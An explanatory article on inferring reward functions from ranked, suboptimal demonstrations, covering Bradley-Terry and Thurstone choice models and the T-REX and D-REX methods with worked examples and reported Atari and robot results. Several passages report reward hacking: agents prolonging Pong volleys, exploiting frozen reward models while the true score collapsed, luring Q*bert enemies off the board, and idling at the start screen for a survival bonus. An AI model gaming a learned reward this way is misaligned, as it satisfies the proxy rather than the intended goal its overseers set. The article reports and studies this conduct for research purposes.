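# Ranking noisy and suboptimal demonstrations to learn a reward function

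## Rewards, demonstrations and models of noisy choice

Learning a reward function from ranked demonstrations is a machine learning technique for inferring the goal of a task from attempts at it, even when none of the attempts is good. A person or program makes the attempts, some procedure ranks them from worst to best, and a learner searches for a scoring rule, the reward function, that would explain the ranking. A second round of training then optimises behaviour against that rule. If the rule is right, the resulting behaviour can be better than every attempt.

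People can rank the demonstrations by watching and comparing them. The learner can also generate a ranking by imitating the demonstrator, replacing some of the imitation's actions with random ones, and ranking attempts with more randomness lower. Both methods use mathematics from models of fallible human choice that psychologists and statisticians developed between the 1920s and the 1970s.

### A robot crosses a room

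Take a robot that must cross a room from the door to a charging dock, with a rug in the way. It moves one floor tile at a time. It earns 20 points for reaching the dock, loses 1 for every step, and loses another 4 for every step that lands on the rug. The robot's position is its state, each move is an action, and the points are the reward. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. One complete crossing, written down as a sequence of states and actions, is a trajectory, and the sum of rewards along it is its return. (Many papers discount, which means that they multiply later rewards by a factor slightly below one. The sums here are plain.)

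The straight path takes six steps, three of them on the rug, and has a return of 20 − 6 − 12 = 2. A close detour around the rug takes ten steps and has a return of 10. A wide detour takes twelve steps and has a return of 8.

Now suppose that nobody has written the reward down, and the robot has only recordings of a person steering it with a joystick. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to predict the person's action from the state. If the person always takes the wide detour, a good clone does too, and earns 8. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function instead. A reward function still applies after someone moves the rug, and a planner can use it to look for routes the person never took. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every route optimal, so assuming that the person behaves optimally is not enough to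 identify the right reward function. The learner also needs a model of how the person's behaviour depends on the reward, including how it departs from optimal.

### Choosing between two routes, and among many

Start with a judge who watches two crossings and names the better one. Judges slip, and they presumably slip more often when the two crossings are almost equally good. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model of this in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s. For trajectories A and B with returns R(A) and R(B),

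P(A preferred to B) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))].

The second form is the logistic function of the difference in returns. The constant β, called the inverse temperature, sets how closely choices follow the returns. When β is zero, the judge chooses either option with equal probability, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the option with the higher return approaches 1.

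Duncan Luce's choice rule of 1959 extends this to any number of options by having the judge pick each option with probability proportional to exp(βR). The rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) defines as the property that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two items does not depend on which third item is also on offer. This strong assumption fits badly when some options are near-copies of each other. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the Plackett-Luce model of whole rankings, in which the judge picks a winner from the full set, removes it, and repeats this with the remaining options until none are left.

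The three routes across the room, with returns of 10, 8 and 2, give these probabilities:

| Event | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 preferred to 8 | 55.0% | 88.1% |
| 8 preferred to 2 | 64.6% | 99.8% |
| 10 preferred to 2 | 69.0% | 99.97% |
| 10 chosen from all three | 44.1% | 88.1% |
| 8 chosen from all three | 36.1% | 11.9% |
| 2 chosen from all three | 19.8% | 0.03% |
| Full ranking in the right order | 28.5% | 87.8% |

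A judge who ranked at random would get the full order right one time in six, so a judge with β = 0.1 is only modestly better than chance. At β = 1, the judge still ranks the two detours in the wrong order in about one comparison in eight, but almost never prefers the path across the rug.

In practice, the learner starts from the choices and adjusts a reward function to make them as probable as possible under the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Only the differences matter, so returns of 110, 108 and 102 would give exactly the same table. Doubling the original returns and halving β would also leave the table unchanged. A reward function fitted to comparisons therefore has no natural zero or unit.

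### Where the logistic curve comes from

The exponentials follow from a particular model of error. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (2013) describes random utility models, in which each option has a fixed average value plus a noise term, usually independent across options. The judge compares the noisy values and picks the larger. The distribution of the noise determines the form of the choice probabilities.

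Suppose the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a single-peaked curve with a longer tail on the right, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Let the judge's impression of route A be βR(A) plus one such draw, and the impression of B be βR(B) plus another, independent one. Write a = exp(βR(A)) and b = exp(βR(B)). The impression of A then has density a·e^(−x)·exp(−a·e^(−x)), which is the density that *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020) gives, in slightly different notation. The impression of B falls below x with probability exp(−b·e^(−x)). Route A wins whenever its impression lands at some x and B's lands below it, so

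P(A preferred to B) = ∫ a·e^(−x) · exp(−a·e^(−x)) · exp(−b·e^(−x)) dx, over all x.

Substituting u = e^(−x) turns this into

∫ a·exp(−(a + b)u) du, for u from 0 to infinity, which equals a / (a + b).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula. Each further option adds one more term to the exponent, and the same integral then gives the Luce rule. Equivalently, we can replace the impressions with alarm clocks that ring after exponentially distributed random times, clock A at rate a and clock B at rate b, and the judge picks whichever rings first. The derivation also shows that the spread of the judge's errors, measured in units of return, is proportional to 1/β.

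The Gumbel distribution is rather special here, at least in theory. *Leading the field* (2014) cites a result, discussed by Yellott in 1977, that among models that add independent, identically distributed errors to fixed scores, only Plackett-Luce satisfies Luce's axioms.

The older tradition used the bell curve instead. In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began from the observation that the same person gives different verdicts on the same pair of stimuli on different occasions. He concluded that the inner response to a stimulus fluctuates, and he defined his psychological scale so that the fluctuations would follow a normal distribution. In his simplest case, with equal spread s for every stimulus and no correlation between them, the difference of two responses has standard deviation √2·s. The result is the probit form,

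P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(R(A) − R(B)) / (√2·s)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Thurstone was careful about the correlation too. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both handwriting specimens at once, in which case the errors partly cancel and the comparison is more reliable than either impression. The independent-error models leave this out. They also give every option the same spread of errors, however ambiguous it is, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) drops that restriction: its wider model of scores reduces to Bradley-Terry when every score has a Gumbel distribution of one fixed shape.

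The two curves are close for most purposes but differ in the tails. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (2025) compared them in a ranking problem and found that simulated results with Gaussian noise closely mimicked the exact results for Gumbel noise. If the spread s is set so that the probit judge agrees with the β = 1 judge on the two detours, at 88.1%, then on the close detour against the rug, a gap of 8, the logistic judge errs about once in 3,000 comparisons and the probit judge about once in 800,000. Few datasets could show this difference directly, but it matters when fitting a reward by maximum likelihood, because the tail determines how much a single surprising label affects the fit.

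### One formula for judges and for demonstrators

So far the person has only watched. The same exponential form also serves as a model of the person with the joystick. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, bring the two together by treating each kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, made with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). For a judge, the set contains the two trajectories on the screen. For a demonstrator, it contains every trajectory the person could have produced:

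P(demonstration ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Σ exp(βR(ξ′)), summed over all possible trajectories ξ′.

Researchers call such a demonstrator Boltzmann-rational, after the distribution of the same form in physics. Jeon and colleagues also justify the form by noting that, among all ways of choosing with the same average shortfall from the best reward, it has the greatest entropy. Using it therefore assumes the least about the demonstrator beyond that shortfall. With only the three routes available in the room, β = 1 gives an average return of about 9.8 and β = 0.1 gives about 7.7.

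Two well-known families of inverse reinforcement learning use this model. The Bayesian version multiplies a prior belief over reward functions by the probability of the demonstrations under each. The maximum-entropy version looks for the single reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable. In both, the sum in the denominator is hard to compute, since four possible moves at each step already give more than a million ten-move sequences. Jeon and colleagues list quadratic approximations, Laplace approximations and importance sampling among the ways to avoid computing it exactly. Some methods instead apply the exponential form to one action at a time, replacing the return of the whole trajectory with the action's expected future return.

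A demonstration seems to be much richer evidence than a comparison. In Jeon and colleagues' illustrative grid world, which also has a rug and a goal, one comparison cuts the space of possible rewards in half. If both routes end at the goal, the comparison gives no information about whether the goal is worth reaching. A demonstration shows a preference for the chosen route over every alternative, including those that never reach the goal. But nobody observes the set of alternatives, so the learner has to assume it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead to worse inferences about the reward. For example, the person may not have noticed the gap that makes the close detour possible.

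This is also where the demonstrator model stops helping the learner surpass the demonstrator. Suppose the room has a fourth route, a fourteen-step wander around the rug with a return of 6, and the person always takes the wide detour. The learner fits a reward with two unknowns, a penalty per step and an extra penalty per rug tile. In the maximum-entropy model, the slope of the log-likelihood is proportional to the average feature counts in the demonstrations minus the average counts under the fitted model, so fitting stops when the two match, here at twelve steps and no rug tiles. The fitted reward has a prohibitive penalty for rug tiles and none for steps, which spreads probability evenly over the ten-, twelve- and fourteen-step routes. Their average true return is (10 + 8 + 6)/3 = 8, the same as the demonstrator's. Whenever the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, matching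 the average feature counts also matches the average return. The fitted reward scores the close detour and the wander equally, so it gives a planner no basis for improving on the demonstrator.

Two comparisons would give more information about the reward. If a reliable judge prefers the wide detour to the wander, each step must carry a penalty. If the judge also prefers the wide detour to the rug, the extra penalty for a rug tile must be more than twice the penalty for a step. Any reward that meets both conditions ranks the close detour first. That route has a return of 10 but was never demonstrated, and the best trajectory in the data has a return of 8. Extrapolating beyond the demonstrations in this way requires information about which attempts are worse.

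If the person erred as the demonstrator model's formula describes, taking the three original routes 44%, 36% and 20% of the time, the learner could infer the differences in return from those frequencies. But the person's most common route would then already be the best one, and the learner would only be removing random variation. A consistent habit, such as steering well clear of the rug because the joystick is twitchy, does not look like random variation, so the learner fits a reward that includes it as if it were part of the goal.

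Preference learning tries to recover the same hidden reward as inverse reinforcement learning, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) also notes, but it learns from people's judgements about behaviour instead of from the behaviour itself. It also requires less skill, since many people can recognise a good crossing without being able to steer one.

### A judge who sometimes answers at random

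*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this approach to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip, called them equal, or declined to compare them. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment, and the sum over a clip was that clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training adjusted the network to make the contractors' answers probable, with a tie counting as half a vote for each clip.

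Christiano and colleagues made one change to the formula that matters for everything built on it. They assumed a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random, on the grounds that people have a constant probability of error that does not fade to zero as the reward gap becomes extreme. A random answer is right half the time, so the preference probability becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × (Bradley-Terry probability) + 0.05.

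At β = 1, the 88.1% for the two detours drops only to 84.3%. The 99.97% for the close detour over the rug drops to 95.0%, and no gap can raise it above 95%. The 10% is assumed, not estimated from the contractors' answers, but the idea behind it is plausible, since someone who presses the wrong key does so regardless of how bad the rug is.

The two kinds of error affect the learned reward differently. Under plain Bradley-Terry, a label that contradicts a reward gap of g (with β = 1) lowers the log-likelihood by roughly g, without limit. Under the mixture, the penalty levels off at −log 0.05, or about 3. A few accidental key presses can therefore make a plain Bradley-Terry learner underestimate large gaps. If 5% of the labels on a pair are wrong whatever the gap, the learner's best estimate of that gap is log(0.95/0.05), about 2.9, even when the truth is 8. The mixture avoids this underestimate,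 but when errors don't depend on the gap, how often people agree reveals very little about how much better the better route is. Gaps of 6 and 8 now predict 94.8% and 95.0% agreement, which no realistic number of labels will separate.

### Three places where noise enters

The word "noise" covers three different things in this literature, and methods that look alike on paper often differ in which one they mean.

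Noise enters first through the demonstrator's own errors. The person steering the robot overshoots, hesitates or misses the gap beside the rug, so the recorded trajectory has a lower return than the one they intended. These errors change which trajectories are recorded. The learner is not given the amount of noise, or whether the errors are random or habitual. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is one guess about the form of this noise.

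Label noise is error in comparing the trajectories, rather than in producing them. For example, a judge watches the close detour and the rug route and reports the worse one as better. Bradley-Terry, Thurstone's probit and the 10% mixture are all models of label noise. An inverse temperature appears in models of label noise as well as in the demonstrator model, but the two values can differ, because someone may steer very badly and judge very well.

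Injected noise is randomness that the learner adds on purpose. Suppose the learner has cloned the person's wide detour and now replaces each action with a random one with probability ε. The clone gets through all twelve steps without a replacement 54% of the time at ε = 0.05, but only 7% of the time at ε = 0.2. The learner sets ε, so its value is known exactly, but its effect on the return is not. Ranking the less noisy run above the noisier one relies on the assumption that random actions tend to make this policy worse in this room. That assumption is reasonable for a clone of the wide detour. It is less safe for a clone that drives straight down the middle of the rug, since a random sideways step might take the robot off the rug.

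Injected noise also produces label noise. Occasionally the run at ε = 0.2 cuts a corner by chance and beats the run at ε = 0.05, so the ranking by noise level is wrong for that pair. How often this happens depends on the layout of the room, the cloned policy and the two values of ε. The Gumbel argument for the logistic curve does not carry over to these labels, because no judge compares two impressions to produce them.

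## Demonstrations ranked by people, 2019

In the room with the rug, two comparisons between poor routes were enough to favour a route that nobody had demonstrated. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to deep neural networks in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their method, Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation (T-REX), can work from the raw frames of a video game, whereas earlier methods that learned from rankings used rewards that were weighted sums of hand-chosen features.

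T-REX starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best, which show what happened but not which actions the demonstrator took. It doesn't need a model of the demonstrator's errors, which can be random or habitual, as long as some demonstrations are better than others and the ranking is roughly right. But the ranking carries no information about a fault that all the demonstrations share equally.

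### From an order to a reward

A neural network takes an observation s and outputs a reward r̂(s). Adding up these rewards along a trajectory gives its predicted return. For every pair in which trajectory i ranks below trajectory j, T-REX applies the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 to the predicted returns, and training minimises

The loss is L = − Σ log { exp Σ r̂(s in j) / [exp Σ r̂(s in i) + exp Σ r̂(s in j)] }, where r̂ is the learned reward and the outer sum runs over all pairs in which j is ranked above i.

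Let D be the predicted return of the better trajectory minus that of the worse one. Each pair adds log(1 + e^(−D)) to the loss, which is 0.69 when D = 0, 0.13 when D = 2 and 2.13 when D = −2. Training raises the reward of states in the better trajectory and lowers the reward of states in the worse one, while states that occur equally often in both cancel out. The all-zero reward gives every pair a loss of 0.69, so even with one ranked pair, a reward that predicts a higher return for the better trajectory has a lower loss.

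This stage is ordinary binary classification on recorded data, so it needs no access to the environment. This lets *TROFI* (2025) use the same loss to add rewards to a fixed dataset for offline training.

Twelve demonstrations make only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a network that takes images as input. Brown and colleagues therefore trained on pairs of fragments from the demonstrations. They gave each fragment the rank of its full trajectory, regardless of what happened in the fragment. For simulated robots, they drew 5,000 random pairs of 50-step fragments from 1,000-step trajectories. For most Atari games, they drew 6,000 pairs of fragments, each 50 to 100 observations long.

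Inherited labels are sometimes wrong. Suppose we cut two-step fragments from the close detour (return 10) and the rug route (return 2), where the rug lies under the second, third and fourth steps of the rug route. In 8 of the 45 possible pairs, the fragment from the rug route includes the arrival at the dock and the fragment from the detour doesn't, so the label favours the detour fragment even though its return is lower.

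In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring the fragment from the better trajectory to start no earlier than the fragment from the worse one. In the room, this rule leaves 35 pairs, of which 4 have the wrong label. The rule also encourages the network to assign higher rewards later in a game. DI-engine's *TREX*, the documentation of an open-source implementation, justifies the same rule by saying that later states are usually better. That is an assumption about the task that doesn't follow from the ranking. Short fragments failed altogether for the racing game Enduro, so Brown and colleagues compared whole games instead, keeping only every third to sixth frame.

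Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a new policy to maximise the learned reward. Brown and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy in small steps. For the robots, they averaged the rewards from five networks and added the usual penalty for large joint torques. This penalty alone did not produce forward movement. For Atari, they hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network so that it could not learn to read the score.

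### One ranking in advance

Christiano and colleagues had used essentially the same loss, but they collected judgements while the policy was training, 700 for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. Their contractors judged each clip on its own content. In T-REX, someone ranks whole attempts once, before the policy exists, and the reward then stays fixed.

Fixing the reward before training an agent is risky. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, results were poor, and on Pong the agent sometimes learned to keep volleys going forever without scoring. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues combined expert demonstrations with live comparisons, then froze the finished reward models and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents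 exploited flaws in the reward models, and predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. With live labelling, annotators could mark such behaviour down as soon as it appeared. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises a related objection to T-REX, that a fixed reward can fail in states absent from the demonstrations.

In exchange, T-REX needs far fewer labels. Brown and colleagues report using 66 comparisons per game, versus 3,400 for Ibarz and colleagues, although the Ibarz scores they quote come from runs with 6,800. T-REX scored higher on three of the seven games that both groups tested (Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest) and lower on the other four. Its demonstrations were worse by a factor of 38 on average. The two groups also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the scores don't isolate the quality of the rewards.

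### Simulated robots and Atari games

The first tests used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, whose task is to move forward as fast as possible. The demonstrator was a PPO agent partway through training on the true reward. Brown and colleagues saved the agent at regular intervals, recorded one trajectory from each saved version, and kept only the worst trajectories. The figures in the table are distances travelled, and later stages include better trajectories. The column for ranking by time is from a separate test described below.

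| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true return | T-REX, ranked by time | PPO on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
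| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

With the true ranking, T-REX exceeded the best demonstration in seven of eight cases. On Hopper, it learned from nine very poor demonstrations and performed almost as well as a policy trained on the true reward. The limits of extrapolation were clearer on HalfCheetah, where the worst demonstrations showed a crawl and the resulting policy only crawled faster. T-REX did badly on Ant, where the learned reward was also less closely correlated with the true one.

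For Atari, Brown and colleagues used twelve full games played by PPO agents at different points in training. The table below also includes their later test, which used rankings from online workers.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Workers' accuracy on pairs | T-REX, workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
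| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven of the eight games. Some of the learned rewards seem to capture the goal. In Space Invaders, the predicted reward was highest for a screen with no aliens left, which no demonstration had reached.

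The Q*bert result is less convincing, despite the very high score. The learned reward extrapolated poorly, and the policy earned its points with a trick absent from the demonstrations, repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner, like the endless volleys Christiano and colleagues had seen. Brown and colleagues squashed the Atari rewards into the range from 0 to 1, which may have contributed because every extra frame then added reward.

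The Atari scores are also the best of three training runs. A user without access to the true score could not reliably pick that run, and so should probably expect lower scores.

### Novice human players

All of these demonstrations came from programs. Brown and colleagues took human demonstrations from *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017), which contains about 45 hours of play recorded through a website. For each of five Atari titles, they selected twelve games played by novices and ranked them by their true scores.

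The policy scored higher than the best novice on Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It scored lower on Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600).

Beating these novices is a low standard, since the best player in the full dataset scored 41,425 on Q*bert. On Video Pinball, Kurin and colleagues found that uniformly random actions averaged 30,368, more than T-REX achieved. The two papers may have used different evaluation settings, but T-REX's score on that game is weak evidence that it learned the goal. Its Q*bert and Space Invaders scores are stronger evidence, since random play averaged only about 160 on each.

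Brown and colleagues point out that the games T-REX failed on, such as Hero, involve mazes and several competing objectives. *SPLASH!* (2025) suggests another reason for the failures, that different parts of a long task are hard to compare. For example, a fragment from the first room of a maze and one from the fifth may have little in common except their inherited ranks.

### How wrong the ranking can be

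So far the rankings contained no mistakes, apart from those introduced by cutting fragments. To test how T-REX handles ranking errors, Brown and colleagues took the Hopper stage 1 demonstrations in their true order, randomly swapped adjacent trajectories, and measured the share of all pairs that ended up in the wrong order. They repeated this nine times at each noise level. Performance declined gradually, and T-REX tolerated up to about 15% of pairs being in the wrong order.

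Swapping two neighbours in a sorted list of nine trajectories is a mild error, because it reverses only one of the 36 pairs. An error rate of 15% is about five wrong pairs. For two trajectories d places apart to change order, at least d pairs must be wrong, because every trajectory between them must also be out of order with at least one of the two. Five wrong pairs therefore can't reverse the best and the worst of the nine, which are eight places apart.

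The pairs that change order also tend to have similar returns, so the Bradley-Terry penalty for a wrong label is small. Compared with a correct label, mislabelling the two detours in the room would raise the true reward's penalty by 2, and mislabelling the close detour against the rug route would raise it by 8. A judge who misunderstands the task or clicks at random also makes mistakes with large penalties, and the swap test provides little information about those.

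The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much damage wrong labels do. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which makes most of its mistakes on close pairs. Although 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones, more data still brought the expected improvement. However, *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that Bradley-Terry reward learning degrades once more than 10% of labels are wrong. Large datasets can tolerate even random labels to some extent. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model for language scored 80% on a benchmark with a quarter of its labels corrupted at random, 76% with half, and 53%, close to chance, with all of them. T-REX has only a few dozen original labels, so mistakes are much less likely to average out.

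Brown and colleagues ran the test with real people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers read a short description of an Atari game, watched two of its twelve demonstrations side by side, and chose the better one or answered "Not Sure". The researchers collected six labels per pair, took the most common answer, and dropped pairs that came out as a tie or "Not Sure", which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs per game. They report an accuracy of 63% to 88%, but their appendix puts Enduro at 58.6%.

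With these labels, T-REX still beat the best demonstration on five of the eight games. But label accuracy did not predict success very well. Workers ranked 34 of 54 pairs correctly in Beam Rider and 34 of 58 in Enduro, not far above guessing. The Beam Rider policy did as well as with the true ranking, while the Enduro policy scored almost nothing. On Pong, the policy fell short of the best demonstration despite nearly 80% label accuracy. The published results give only overall accuracy, so it's unclear whether workers mostly confused demonstrations of similar quality, as in the swap test, or also made larger mistakes. Luck could also explain some of the differences, since each game had three runs and only the best was reported.

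Checking the learned reward against more data of the same kind may not reveal the problem. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compares a reward learned from noisy preferences with one learned from clean preferences. The first was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it on the states that the policy visited during reinforcement learning.

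### Ranking by time

Brown and colleagues also tried a ranking that required no judge. They ordered the same robot demonstrations by when the PPO agent had produced them, with the latest ranked best. The results were broadly similar to those with the true ranking, though clearly worse on two Hopper stages (see the first table). Brown and colleagues report that this version beat both imitation methods they tested everywhere except Ant stage 2. Their appendix contains a second exception, Hopper stage 3, where generative adversarial imitation learning reached 12.6, compared with 11.2 for the time-based ranking. That method trains a policy to be indistinguishable from the demonstrator.

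A time-based ranking assumes that the demonstrator pursues the same goal throughout and usually gets better at it. Occasional setbacks only add label noise. A person who starts on the rug and later discovers the detours would produce demonstrations in a useful order. Someone who gets tired, or who moves from the close detour to the wide one after a scare with the joystick, would teach the learner that longer routes are better. PPO training on the true reward is a favourable case, because PPO is designed to increase that reward. The experimenters had also used true returns to choose which trajectories to keep.

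Other methods assume more about how the demonstrator learns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) assumes that each update follows the gradient, the direction in which expected return rises fastest, and infers the reward from the updates. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes a small learning rate that the observer knows. These assumptions are plausible for a training algorithm but much less so for a person. T-REX needs only the order of the attempts, but it ignores how the demonstrator changed between them.

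Many demonstrators aren't learning, however. Recordings from one competent but imperfect driver, for example, can't be usefully ranked by when they were made, so someone who understands the goal has to compare them. Twelve attempts require at most 66 comparisons, but a hundred make 4,950 pairs, and collecting six opinions on each pair multiplies the work by six. An efficient sorting method would need fewer comparisons, but a person would still have to watch every attempt. Within months, three members of the T-REX team addressed this problem in *Ranking-Based Reward Extrapolation without Rankings* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019). They noted that ranked demonstrations can be difficult to obtain, and had the learner produce its own by adding noise to a cloned policy.

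## Demonstrations ranked by the amount of noise added, 2019

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), which uses the T-REX loss but replaces human rankings with rankings based on injected noise. When a cloned policy makes two attempts at a task, the attempt with less noise is ranked higher. The ranking assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour, and that adding noise makes the cloned policy steadily worse until it acts completely at random.

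### The algorithm

D-REX has five steps:

1. Train a cloned policy on the demonstrations.
2. Choose a schedule of noise levels. At each level ε, run the clone several times, replacing each action with a uniformly random one with probability ε.
3. For every pair of runs with different noise levels, label the less noisy run as better.
4. Fit a reward network to these labels with the T-REX loss.
5. Train a new policy on the learned reward with reinforcement learning.

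In the room with the rug, noise sends a clone of the wide detour off course, so its noisier runs take more steps, touch the rug more often and sometimes never reach the dock. A reward that fits the ranking should therefore favour the dock and penalise steps and rug tiles. Brown and colleagues give the same intuition in terms of features. A feature that is more common in noisier runs probably lowers the return, while one that is equally common at every noise level probably doesn't matter.

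D-REX uses the same loss as T-REX, so it shares its weaknesses. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constructs a small dataset on which every reward that best fits the T-REX model leads to a poor policy, and notes that the example also applies to D-REX.

For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues cloned a single 1,000-step demonstration and ran the clone five times at each of 20 noise levels, from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. For Atari, they cloned ten demonstrations and ran the clone 20 times at each of five levels: 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each schedule produces 100 runs, none of which a person has to watch. The robot runs form 4,750 pairs with different noise levels and the Atari runs form 4,000, compared with 66 pairs from the twelve demonstrations in T-REX.

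As in T-REX, the reward networks learned from fragments of these runs. For each robot, Brown and colleagues trained three networks, each on 5,000 pairs of fragments of up to 50 steps, and averaged their outputs. For each Atari game, they trained one network on 40,000 pairs of fragments, each 50 to 200 frames long. They kept the rule that the fragment from the better run must start no earlier than the fragment from the worse run.

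D-REX doesn't need a judge, but unlike T-REX, it needs the demonstrator's actions to learn a reward. It also needs an environment in which the clone can behave almost at random, which could be slow or dangerous with a physical robot. The *D-REX Project Page* gives the example of a robot that has downloaded YouTube videos of a task without knowing which ones are good. The tested version of D-REX couldn't use such videos directly, because they don't record actions. Brown and colleagues suggest imitation from observation as a future remedy.

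The Atari rankings also contain a little human judgement. For each game, Brown and colleagues added four 500-step runs in which the player does nothing, and ranked them below everything else. Without these runs, the learned reward often included a small bonus for staying alive, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen collecting it. They acknowledge that this adds some domain knowledge, because it assumes that doing nothing is usually worse than trying.

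### When noise makes a clone worse

Brown and colleagues support the ranking rule with a short calculation. Suppose that there are |A| possible actions and that exactly one of them is optimal in each state. Let c be the probability that the clone chooses the optimal action. (The paper calls this β, which here already stands for the inverse temperature.) With probability 1 − ε, the clone's own action goes through, and it is wrong with probability 1 − c. With probability ε, a random action replaces it, and that action is wrong with probability (|A| − 1)/|A|. The total probability of a suboptimal action is

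p(ε) = (1 − c)(1 − ε) + ε(|A| − 1)/|A|.

This is a straight line in ε with slope (|A| − 1)/|A| − (1 − c) = c − 1/|A|. Noise therefore raises the error rate only if the clone chooses the optimal action with probability greater than 1/|A|, the rate for a uniformly random policy. With four actions, as in Breakout, the threshold is 25%. The table shows the error rate for a clone above the threshold and one below it.

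| Noise level ε | Clone right 70% of the time | Clone right 20% of the time | Same 20% clone, approximation for many actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 80.0% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 41.3% | 78.8% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 77.5% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 63.8% | 76.3% | 95% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% |

The ranking is backwards for the clone that is right 20% of the time, because every label based on the amount of noise marks the run with the higher expected error rate as better.

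The last column shows a simplification that Brown and colleagues make next. If the number of actions is large, (|A| − 1)/|A| is close to 1 and the error rate is approximately 1 − c(1 − ε). This expression rises with ε for any clone that is ever right, so the approximation removes the threshold. This does little harm when there are many actions, as in the full set of 18 Atari joystick moves, where the threshold is under 6%, but with four actions the approximation can reverse the conclusion.

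The calculation also shows how reliable individual labels are. Over T independent steps, the expected number of errors is T × p(ε), and in long runs the actual number is usually close to this. For the 70% clone in a 1,000-step run, the expected number is 300 without noise, about 320 at ε = 0.05 and 435 at ε = 0.3. Chance will put a run at ε = 0 and a run at ε = 0.05 in the wrong order about 14% of the time, but will almost never misorder runs at ε = 0 and ε = 0.3.

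Fragments are much less reliable. In this model, if we split ties evenly, a 50-step fragment at ε = 0 has fewer errors than one at ε = 0.05 only about 60% of the time, and fewer than one at ε = 0.3 about 92% of the time. These figures don't transfer exactly to the robots, which have continuous actions, but they suggest why Brown and colleagues discarded pairs of robot runs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3. Doing so leaves 2,625 of the 4,750 pairs, and they report that it made reward learning more stable.

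The calculation assumes that the clone is equally accurate everywhere and that each state is independent of the one before. Neither assumption holds for a clone that gets stuck. In Breakout, the player has to press a button to release a new ball after missing one. A clone that never presses it makes a mistake in only one situation, but stays in that situation forever. With a little noise, the clone eventually presses the button by chance and scores higher. Brown and colleagues found that most of their Atari games needed some noise for similar reasons, so their schedule starts at 0.02 instead of 0. In those games, the assumption that more noise means worse behaviour fails at the lowest noise levels.

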